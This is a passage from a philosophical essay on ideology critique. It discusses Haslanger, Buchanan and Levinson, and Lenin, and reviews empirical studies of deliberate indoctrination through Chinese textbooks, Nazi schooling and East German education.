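The German philosopher Robin Celikates reached a position close to Rosen's in a 2006 article. Buchanan and Levinson quote his view that critique must be "located on the same level as the ordinary situations it aims at". People already accuse one another of unfairness, ask for reasons and reject weak excuses. Celikates's critic does the same things more consistently and with better information, so he doesn't have to explain how critics acquire special abilities.

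Buchanan and Levinson object that ideology may have distorted the ordinary practices, or the facts that people rely on when they use them. Suppose the patriarchal household settles its disputes at the dinner table. Everyone has to give reasons, but a daughter's word counts for less than her brother's. A critic who argues by the same rules, only more carefully, will still lack the daughter's evidence. And if the whole family believes that the aunt left home because she was mad, careful reasoning from that premise will mislead them.

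Celikates gives at least a partial reply in later work, which Haslanger quotes. He says that the critic should first find and remove whatever keeps people from criticising their own situation, and then let them look for answers themselves. At the dinner table, this means making sure the daughter is heard before anyone decides what daughters owe their fathers. The critic's claim is also fairly easy to check, since anyone can count how often the men interrupt her. But the critic still has to judge which silences matter, because the family may be right to ignore a cousin who says that the moon controls the harvest.

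Buchanan and Levinson observe that the most extreme worry, that ideology has corrupted every standard of evidence, resembles sceptical puzzles in other areas of philosophy. It casts as much doubt on defenders of the social order as on its critics, and also on the evidence that ideology corrupts anything at all. A critic can reasonably set it aside and ask whether a particular standard is trustworthy.

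Even a critic who checks the facts may be misled by them, as when families school only their sons and then point out that men handle affairs better. Haslanger (2023), in *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values*, gives the example of letting Nestlé drain local springs to bottle the water. As the public supply gets worse, residents have good reason to buy bottled water, and their purchases seem to show that it was right to grant Nestlé the springs. The critic therefore has to ask what the tap water was like before, or what it is like in a town that refused, as well as whether people want bottled water.

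### Consciousness raising

Haslanger thinks people can learn to ask such questions by talking to others in the same position. Feminists in the late 1960s called this "consciousness raising", and Haslanger describes how it can turn a vague resentment into a claim that other people ought to take seriously.

Critique often begins with what the political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls a "gut refusal", a feeling that one won't go along with something. A refusal is not yet a complaint, since a child who whines about bedtime also refuses but gives her parents no reason to change it. The person refusing has to find out whether the trouble lies with her, with one unpleasant individual, or with how people in her position generally fare. If a man slights everyone who wears a baseball cap because of some old association, the trouble lies with him, and no reform of society would help the people he slights.

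She can't easily tell these cases apart alone, partly because people are ashamed to mention how others have treated them. So she compares experiences with others in her position, in a place where members of the dominant group can't correct them. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black women who began meeting in 1974, discovered that people had considered all of them ugly because they were clever. Each could have attributed this to her own looks. They invented the term "smart-ugly" for it, which made the pattern easier to recognise.

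The group then forms a hypothesis about which practices cause the pattern, tests it against social science research, and revises it if necessary. Haslanger thinks a moral claim is warranted when a group has reached it this way and followed sound rules of inquiry. These include guarding against bias inside the group, where some members usually have more power than others.

Her more recent example comes from a high school in Bethesda, Maryland, where girls learned that boys had rated their looks to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention and considered the matter closed. Forty girls protested at the main office, and the school held a two-and-a-half-hour meeting at which several girls described earlier harassment and abuse. The boy responsible for the list said that it hadn't seemed so terrible in a culture where such talk was normal. His remark supports the girls' view that the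 list was more than one boy's cruelty, although a survey of the pupils would have been better evidence than a few speeches.

People can come away from meetings of neo-Nazis or opponents of vaccination with the same sense of sudden clarity. Haslanger uses these examples and says that seeing the world anew doesn't show that the new view is right. These groups' demands rest on factual claims that evidence can refute, so nobody has to honour the demands, even if the members will never be persuaded.

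Her test is less decisive when neither group has made an obvious factual mistake. In the 1970s, many American feminists concluded that full-time housework left wives dangerously dependent on their husbands. Women who followed the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly also felt that they had seen through something, and concluded that feminists and the proposed Equal Rights Amendment threatened a wife's right to her husband's support. Both sides worried about what would happen to a wife with no income of her own. Evidence could settle part of their dispute. If courts seldom made husbands pay, the right Schlafly's followers were defending was worth less than they thought. If most divorced women who found jobs remained poor, the feminists had expected too much of employment.

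But a woman could accept all the figures and still think that raising children at home is the better life and that the law should protect it. Haslanger says sound rules of inquiry should draw partly on the experience of people in the subordinate group, and both groups of women could cite their own experience. She allows that some disagreements may be purely moral, and admits that her argument is seriously incomplete without an account of objectivity.

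Haslanger calls a warranted claim *pro tanto*, meaning that it gives everyone a real reason to change the practice, but other reasons may outweigh it. Suppose a town can afford one new bus service. Wheelchair users have shown that they can't board the present buses, and night cleaners have shown that they can't get home safely. Both claims may be warranted and the vote may be fair, but one group will lose. Haslanger follows the political theorist Danielle Allen, who argues that in a democracy some citizens are always giving things up for others, and that it is unjust when the same people have to do so repeatedly. If the cleaners lose, it doesn't follow that their claim was mistaken or that the people who voted against them were deluded.

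### What the early abolitionists had in common

Buchanan and Levinson think critics should look for cases in which people saw past the ideology of their own society. Their example is the first British abolitionists, whose moral views most of their contemporaries would have rejected because racist beliefs were so common. Buchanan calls such people "moral pioneers" and finds that they tend to come from privileged backgrounds. Buchanan and Levinson list three conditions that seem to recur in such cases.

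- They can join new groups at little cost if their old associates shun them.
- They have enough influence that others listen to their criticisms.
- They care a great deal about being moral, so a new view of what morality requires gives them a strong motive to act.

The abolitionists show that people can reject an ideology they grew up under, which answers the objection that critics would need to be free of all social influence. The example is stronger if changes in the British economy had not already doomed slavery, because the abolitionists could otherwise be dismissed as merely expressing new commercial interests. According to HistPhil (2023), almost all scholarship on abolition now at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

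The three conditions better explain who was able to start a campaign than who could tell that slavery was wrong. HistPhil quotes a view that also credits formerly enslaved activists and enslaved rebels with ending slavery. The rebels, who risked death, didn't need a well-connected Englishman to tell them what was wrong with it. Privilege may even make injustice harder to see. Haslanger cites Elizabeth Anderson, who reports evidence that people with power over others tend to become less compassionate and more arrogant. Buchanan has described open-ended moral reasoning as something of a luxury good, a claim that *Debating Buchanan's Our Moral Fate* disputes. Buchanan's later book, *Ideology and Revolution* (2025), explains major changes in moral concepts by the struggle between people at the top of hierarchies and those who resist them.

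These conditions also fit people who were badly wrong. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics, was rich, well connected and full of moral zeal. We call the abolitionists pioneers because we agree with them, so a critic who meets all three conditions still has to show that she resembles them and not Galton. Seeing through one ideology also doesn't protect anyone from another. William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade, supported the 1799 law that banned workers from joining together to raise their wages. Buchanan and Levinson themselves say that nobody has yet given a systematic, well-evidenced account of how the first critics in a society free themselves from its ideology.

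### When disagreement becomes a symptom

Critics who are sure they have seen past an ideology may stop listening to people who disagree. Lenin gave them a reason to do so in a 1902 passage that the magazine *Fourth International* later reprinted as *No "Third" Ideology*. He wrote that workers could choose only between bourgeois and socialist ideology, that "there is no middle course", and that to deviate from socialist ideology "in the slightest degree means strengthening bourgeois ideology".

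Even if every political doctrine helps either workers or employers, as Lenin held, it doesn't follow that one party knows which doctrine helps the workers. A proposal that departs from the party's programme might serve them better. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Lenin's view led Marxists to equate class consciousness with the correct party line, and any departure from it with false consciousness.

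In 1921 a group of Russian communists called the Workers' Opposition, many of them trade unionists, proposed that the unions should run industry. The party congress condemned this as a "deviation" and attributed it mainly to the influence of small property owners on the working class. The proposal may have been impractical, and the congress did offer arguments against it. But attributing the proposal to this influence added nothing to those arguments, and it gave the party a reason to treat the group's members as spreading someone else's ideas. At the same congress, the party banned organised factions. Marcuse later insisted that no tribunal may decide for people what they need, but a ruling party can act on such a diagnosis without the agreement of the people it diagnoses.

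The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that revolutionaries who spoke of false consciousness may have meant only that most workers had not yet joined the right movement. On that reading, the diagnosis is ordinary politics, since every party thinks its rivals' supporters are mistaken. But it does not explain why the workers are mistaken, so it gives no reason to discount what they say.

A critic who claims to know why people disagree should be able to say what would prove the claim wrong. Suppose a union organiser thinks that most workers at a warehouse oppose a strike because the managers have lied to them about the strike fund. He can't cite the absence of a strike as evidence, because that is what the lie is supposed to explain. But he can predict that workers who read the audited accounts will change their minds, and test this by showing the accounts to half of them, chosen at random. At the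 start, 30 per cent of each half favour a strike. If support then rises to 55 per cent among those who read the accounts and 31 per cent among the rest, misinformation about the fund probably explains the opposition of about a quarter of the workforce. If support stays near 30 per cent in both halves, he was wrong about why they oppose the strike. If he then says that the deception goes deeper than he thought, he should make another prediction that could fail.

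He should also ask the remaining opponents for their reasons. In her lecture on situated values, Haslanger lists five things that may keep people from accepting a criticism. They may have different basic values, disagree about what is feasible, expect different results, be deeply invested in the present arrangement, or benefit greatly from it. People with the first three reasons may be reasoning soundly. A packer who expects the company to answer a strike by closing the warehouse is making a forecast, and the organiser has to show that the forecast is bad.

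The packers may have excellent reasons for not striking and still deserve more pay, so the organiser can drop his claim that ideology keeps them from striking and still argue that their wages are unjust. He also has to submit to the same test. He could let an opponent of the strike choose the auditor, and say beforehand how small a strike fund would make him call off the strike. If he has been promising six weeks of strike pay and the auditor finds enough for nine days, the workers who distrusted him understood their situation better than he did.

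## What changes when values are instilled on purpose?

If the warehouse managers lied about the strike fund, they knew their claims were false, which makes them unusual among the people theorists of ideology discuss. In the classical theory, as Rosen describes it, the structure of society, not propaganda, produces the beliefs that lead the ruled to accept their rulers. The rulers usually share those beliefs.

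The classical theory replaced a simpler one, in which clever people invent useful beliefs and everyone else accepts them. In a fragment of an ancient Greek play, a character claims that some shrewd man invented all-seeing gods so that people would behave even when nobody was watching. Eighteenth-century critics of religion such as the Baron d'Holbach similarly argued that priests taught people to fear heaven, which made them easier for kings to rule. If that is how it happened, the critic has the simple, though perhaps dangerous, job of exposing a lie.

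Marx and Engels, by contrast, compared ideology to the image in a camera obscura, a dark box in which light from a small hole throws an upside-down picture on the far wall. As a Philosophy Talk post points out, the picture turns over because of how light travels, not because anyone designed the box to do that. The same post calls falsehoods that the powerful knowingly feed the public "propaganda" rather than "ideology". One advantage of Marx and Engels's theory is that it doesn't require a conspiracy. Thousands of priests and teachers would find it hard to keep the same secret for centuries, but they can easily go on teaching something they believe.

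A belief can begin as a lie and later become an ideology. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes to tell the citizens of his ideal city that a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Glaucon doubts that the first generation would believe this, but thinks their sons and later generations might. If he is right, the city's later rulers will sincerely believe they have gold in them, and a critic who arrives a century later will find that no one is lying.

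People can also instil a value on purpose without lying. One father may tell his daughters that he lives for them, knowing that he doesn't. Another may really be devoted to his daughters and have them recite this every evening so that they will obey him. Both fathers chose the lesson for its effect, but only the first lied. Officials who write schoolbooks often believe what they write, so their teaching may be just as calculated without being dishonest.

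### What intention explains

Rosen complained that Marxists had no mechanism to explain why a society would produce the beliefs it needs. An education ministry can be one. In 2001, while preparing a new curriculum, China's Ministry of Education wrote that schools should teach students to see life and the world correctly, and give them "a correct value system". Someone who helped write the new politics textbook predicted that it would "influence an entire generation of young people". Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) quote both statements in *Curriculum and Ideology*. The officials decided what students should think, then commissioned lessons they expected to instill those beliefs. Because this expectation came before the lessons, it can explain them without assuming that Chinese society maintains itself as a living organism does.

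This explains why schools teach a value, but officials may be wrong about what their lessons will do. If they keep teaching a lesson that fails, it persists because they hope it works. Lessons would persist because of their effects, as the giraffe's long neck does, only if a ministry measured the results and dropped the lessons that failed.

Knowing that a value was instilled on purpose also doesn't explain why the people it disadvantages accept it, which is Rosen's harder question. We need evidence about how people respond to deliberate teaching to answer that question.

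### A new politics textbook

Chinese provinces introduced the new high-school curriculum in different years between 2004 and 2010. In each province, the last students to start high school before the change used the old politics textbook, and those who started a year later used the new one. Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. They compared the difference in attitudes between year groups in provinces where the textbook had changed with the difference between the same year groups in provinces where it hadn't. This separates the effect of the textbook from lasting differences between provinces and from general changes in young people's opinions.

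Students who had used the new book trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They saw China as more democratic, but were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and of free markets. The government had wanted all of these changes. Most were between 10 and 20 per cent of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to between the 54th and 58th percentile. On the median question, the book persuaded 8 per cent of the students who wouldn't otherwise have held the view the government wanted. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general didn't change, so the book hadn't simply made students more trusting.

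Other lessons failed. The government wanted students to identify with a multi-ethnic China, but their sense of identity changed only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. It also wanted them to care more about the environment, and if anything they cared less. Students who had used the new book were less likely to have bought shares or bonds, which fits their greater distrust of markets. But the researchers found no clear change in political activity or in how many students had worked with classmates from ethnic minorities.

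The researchers doubt that students gave whatever answers seemed safe, partly because the survey was private and partly because more students rated their trust in the police at 2 out of 5 than at 5. The effects were not limited to the youngest students, and the oldest had left school almost four years earlier.

The result about bribery is especially useful to a critic. Two students from the same province who started high school a year apart have lived under much the same officials, so if different textbooks lead them to disagree about how often those officials take bribes, the officials' conduct can't explain the disagreement. This doesn't show which student is right, since the new book may have corrected a prejudice. It may also have influenced students partly by giving them ordinary information. The word "election" appeared twice in the old book and 120 times in the new one, and students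 who used the new one were more likely to know that China holds village elections.

The study also doesn't show whether these beliefs are reflectively unacceptable in Geuss's sense. The students know that political concerns shape their textbooks, and the book influenced them anyway, but knowing this in general is different from learning that their own trust in the police probably came from a chapter written to produce it. Researchers could show the findings to a random half of the students and question everyone again a month later. If trust fell only among those who had seen the findings, that would be some evidence that their trust had depended on not knowing its source.

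### How long does it last?

Nazi schools taught hatred far more intensively. The official handbook for schooling the Hitler Youth, which young Germans had to join, gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects in 1996 and 2006 surveys of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They classed respondents as committed anti-Semites if their answers to three questions, including whether Jews have too much influence in the world, were strongly hostile. About 4 per cent of all respondents met this definition, compared with about 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s. People in that group were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, and by 2006 they had lived for sixty years under governments that condemned Nazism.

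The teaching worked best where people already agreed with it. From the 1890s, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme had competed in German elections. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed anti-Semite by about 4 percentage points in towns where these parties had won no votes before 1914, and by about 8 points where they had won a tenth of the vote.

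The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town made no difference to the size of the effect, so Voigtländer and Voth attribute it to schools and youth organisations. That is plausible, but both were everywhere, so the study has no comparison group of children who escaped them. People born in the 1930s also shared a childhood of war and defeat, although it isn't obvious why that would have turned them against Jews in particular. Parents in the more anti-Semitic towns may also have passed on some of the prejudice themselves.

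East Germany is a case of longer but less concentrated teaching. Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for economic incentives. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under Communism for longer. NBER's summary of their work, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), reports that about a third of the difference arose because the East had become poorer and so gained from redistribution. The rest could come from indoctrination or from people getting used to the state providing for them.

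Elsayed, Hilbig and colleagues (2025) used a survey from just before reunification and found that East German schooling substantially reduced support for democratic capitalism and for joining the West. How long the effect lasted differed strikingly between men and women.

Using survey answers from 1997 and 2002, Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln calculated that East and West Germans would take one to two generations to hold the same views. Answers to the same questions in 2017 showed that the two groups were converging much more slowly than before. Even among people born in the 1990s, those with East German parents favoured a larger role for the state on some questions. They started school after Communist rule had ended, so they most likely got these views from their families.

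These values outlived the rulers who taught them, so their usefulness to those rulers can't explain why they lasted. This is also a problem for Aytac and Rossi's test for self-justifying power, which condemns an outlook only if hierarchical power explains why it is common *and* the outlook helps keep that power in place. A ten-year-old Nazi schoolboy's hatred of Jews might have met both conditions in 1940. By 1996 the Nazi order had been gone for half a century, so his hatred no longer met the second condition, but if he had learned nothing since, his reasons for it were still just as bad.

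Aytac and Rossi could answer that his belief is no longer ideological but is still unjustified, because it came from a source that nobody should trust. That seems right. If so, the second condition lets critics identify which bad beliefs support an existing order, but it is not part of what makes a belief bad.

### Did the losers accept it?

None of these studies is mainly about people who accept a value that harms them. Students at Peking University belong to China's educated elite and have a good chance of doing well under the officials they learned to trust. Nazi schools taught children to despise other people, and Voigtländer and Voth left out anyone whose parents and grandparents weren't German. East Germans come closer, since they lived under a dictatorship that most of them could not leave. But the belief that lasted, that the state should look after people, was the part of the official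 teaching that promised them something. They were much less attached to the state that taught it. In East Germany's only free parliamentary election, in March 1990, an alliance that promised rapid unification with the West came first with 48 per cent of the vote.

Cantoni and colleagues mention research by Vasiliki Fouka on policies that American authorities adopted early in the twentieth century to make German-Americans assimilate. Fouka's evidence suggests that the policies backfired.

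This pattern suggests that deliberate teaching works best when it flatters pupils, promises them something or confirms what their parents already think. But such teaching may still persuade people to accept a bad position in society. German-Americans had their own families, churches and newspapers, whereas a daughter whose parents, teachers and priest all agree about her place may never hear anyone question it.

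### Daughters made to order

The hardest case for a critic is teaching that changes what people want and how they judge, as well as what they believe. Suppose the fathers of the patriarchal society open a school for their daughters. Over thirty years, they try three sets of lessons and keep the one whose graduates argue least. These graduates take real pleasure in obeying and would hate to be in charge of anything. They also think a value deserves trust if it comes from people who love you, and only a cold-hearted person would ask who gained from it.

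Geuss's test requires the critic to show the graduates how they came to value obedience. When the critic gives them the minutes, which record their fathers' efforts to instill it, they are touched that their fathers went to so much trouble. They value obedience as much as before, so their outlook passes the test.

The critic can still look for a standard that the school left alone. The fathers want wives who notice when a grocer cheats them, so the graduates have to know to be wary of people with something to gain. The critic can ask them why this doesn't apply to fathers. If they answer that fathers are different because fathers love them, the critic can ask how they know, and they may begin to wonder. But if the school had prepared them well enough for this conversation, the critic would have no argument left.

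A critic who follows Habermas might object that the graduates acquired their values under coercion. Nobody threatened them, so the critic would have to count the upbringing itself as coercion. Everyone has had an upbringing, so the critic would also need to explain why this one is worse without relying on the fact that it taught obedience.

The interest standard does no better at first. A graduate who has read the minutes is well informed, and nobody will punish her for changing her mind, but she still wants to obey. The critic could ask what she would have wanted if she had gone to a different school. She would probably have wanted something else, but so would that school's graduates if they had gone to this one, so the critic needs a reason to prefer one school's graduates over the other's as judges.

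Some interests don't depend on what a person wants. A school can teach a woman to be content when her husband refuses to pay for a doctor, but it can't make her well. If the graduates die young, or end up destitute when their husbands die, the critic can say that obedience harms them, whatever they think of it. But fathers who pay for good doctors and provide for widows would escape this criticism, and their rule might last longest.

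The test for self-justifying power gives a different result, because it doesn't depend on what the graduates think or want. The minutes show that the fathers' power explains why the outlook is so common, and that the outlook helps keep them in charge. Both conditions hold, so the critic should debunk the graduates' belief that fathers have a right to rule.

Aytac and Rossi apply their test whether or not the powerful spread their outlook deliberately, so using it doesn't require the minutes as proof of intent. Their usual reason for distrusting the powerful is that people reason in self-serving ways without noticing. A cynical founder of the school isn't fooling himself in this way, but his lessons are even weaker evidence for what they teach, because he chose them only for their effects and would have taught them whether or not they were true.

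Even so, the test may miss much of what the school has done. A graduate who says that fathers are entitled to rule is making a claim, and the minutes show that her schooling gave her no good reason to believe it. If she says only that she enjoys obeying her father, she isn't relying on anyone's word, and she is probably right. Aytac and Rossi extend their test to dispositions as well as beliefs, but it detects a lack of justification, and people don't need evidence to enjoy something. The test would therefore give us very little reason to criticise a school that shaped only its pupils' tastes and not their opinions.

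The fathers may say that the school makes everybody happier. Aytac and Rossi reply to such defences that the idea of social utility often works as ideology itself, especially when elites with a stake in the existing order spread it. That is a good reason not to take the fathers' word for it, but they could still be right. An outsider could try to find out by comparing the graduates with women from other schools, though the results would be hard to interpret because the school has also taught its graduates what to count as happiness.

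One can also object to what the fathers did without finding fault in the women. The fathers decided what sort of people their daughters would become, and did it to save themselves trouble. This is a moral complaint, so Haslanger could make it, but a critic who avoids moral premises could not. It would stand even if every graduate led a long and happy life. Unlike the three tests, it also depends on intention, since parents who passed on the same tastes without thinking about it would deserve less blame.

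No school in these studies came close to this one. The Chinese textbook shifted most attitudes by no more than a fifth of a standard deviation, and about nine in ten of the Germans born in the 1930s were not committed anti-Semites when surveyed. Alfons Heck, who started school under the Nazis and rose to a high position in the Hitler Youth, recalled in a memoir that "we swallowed our daily dose of nationalistic instruction as naturally as our morning milk". By the time he wrote that, forty years after the war, he had long seen the instruction as something done to him.
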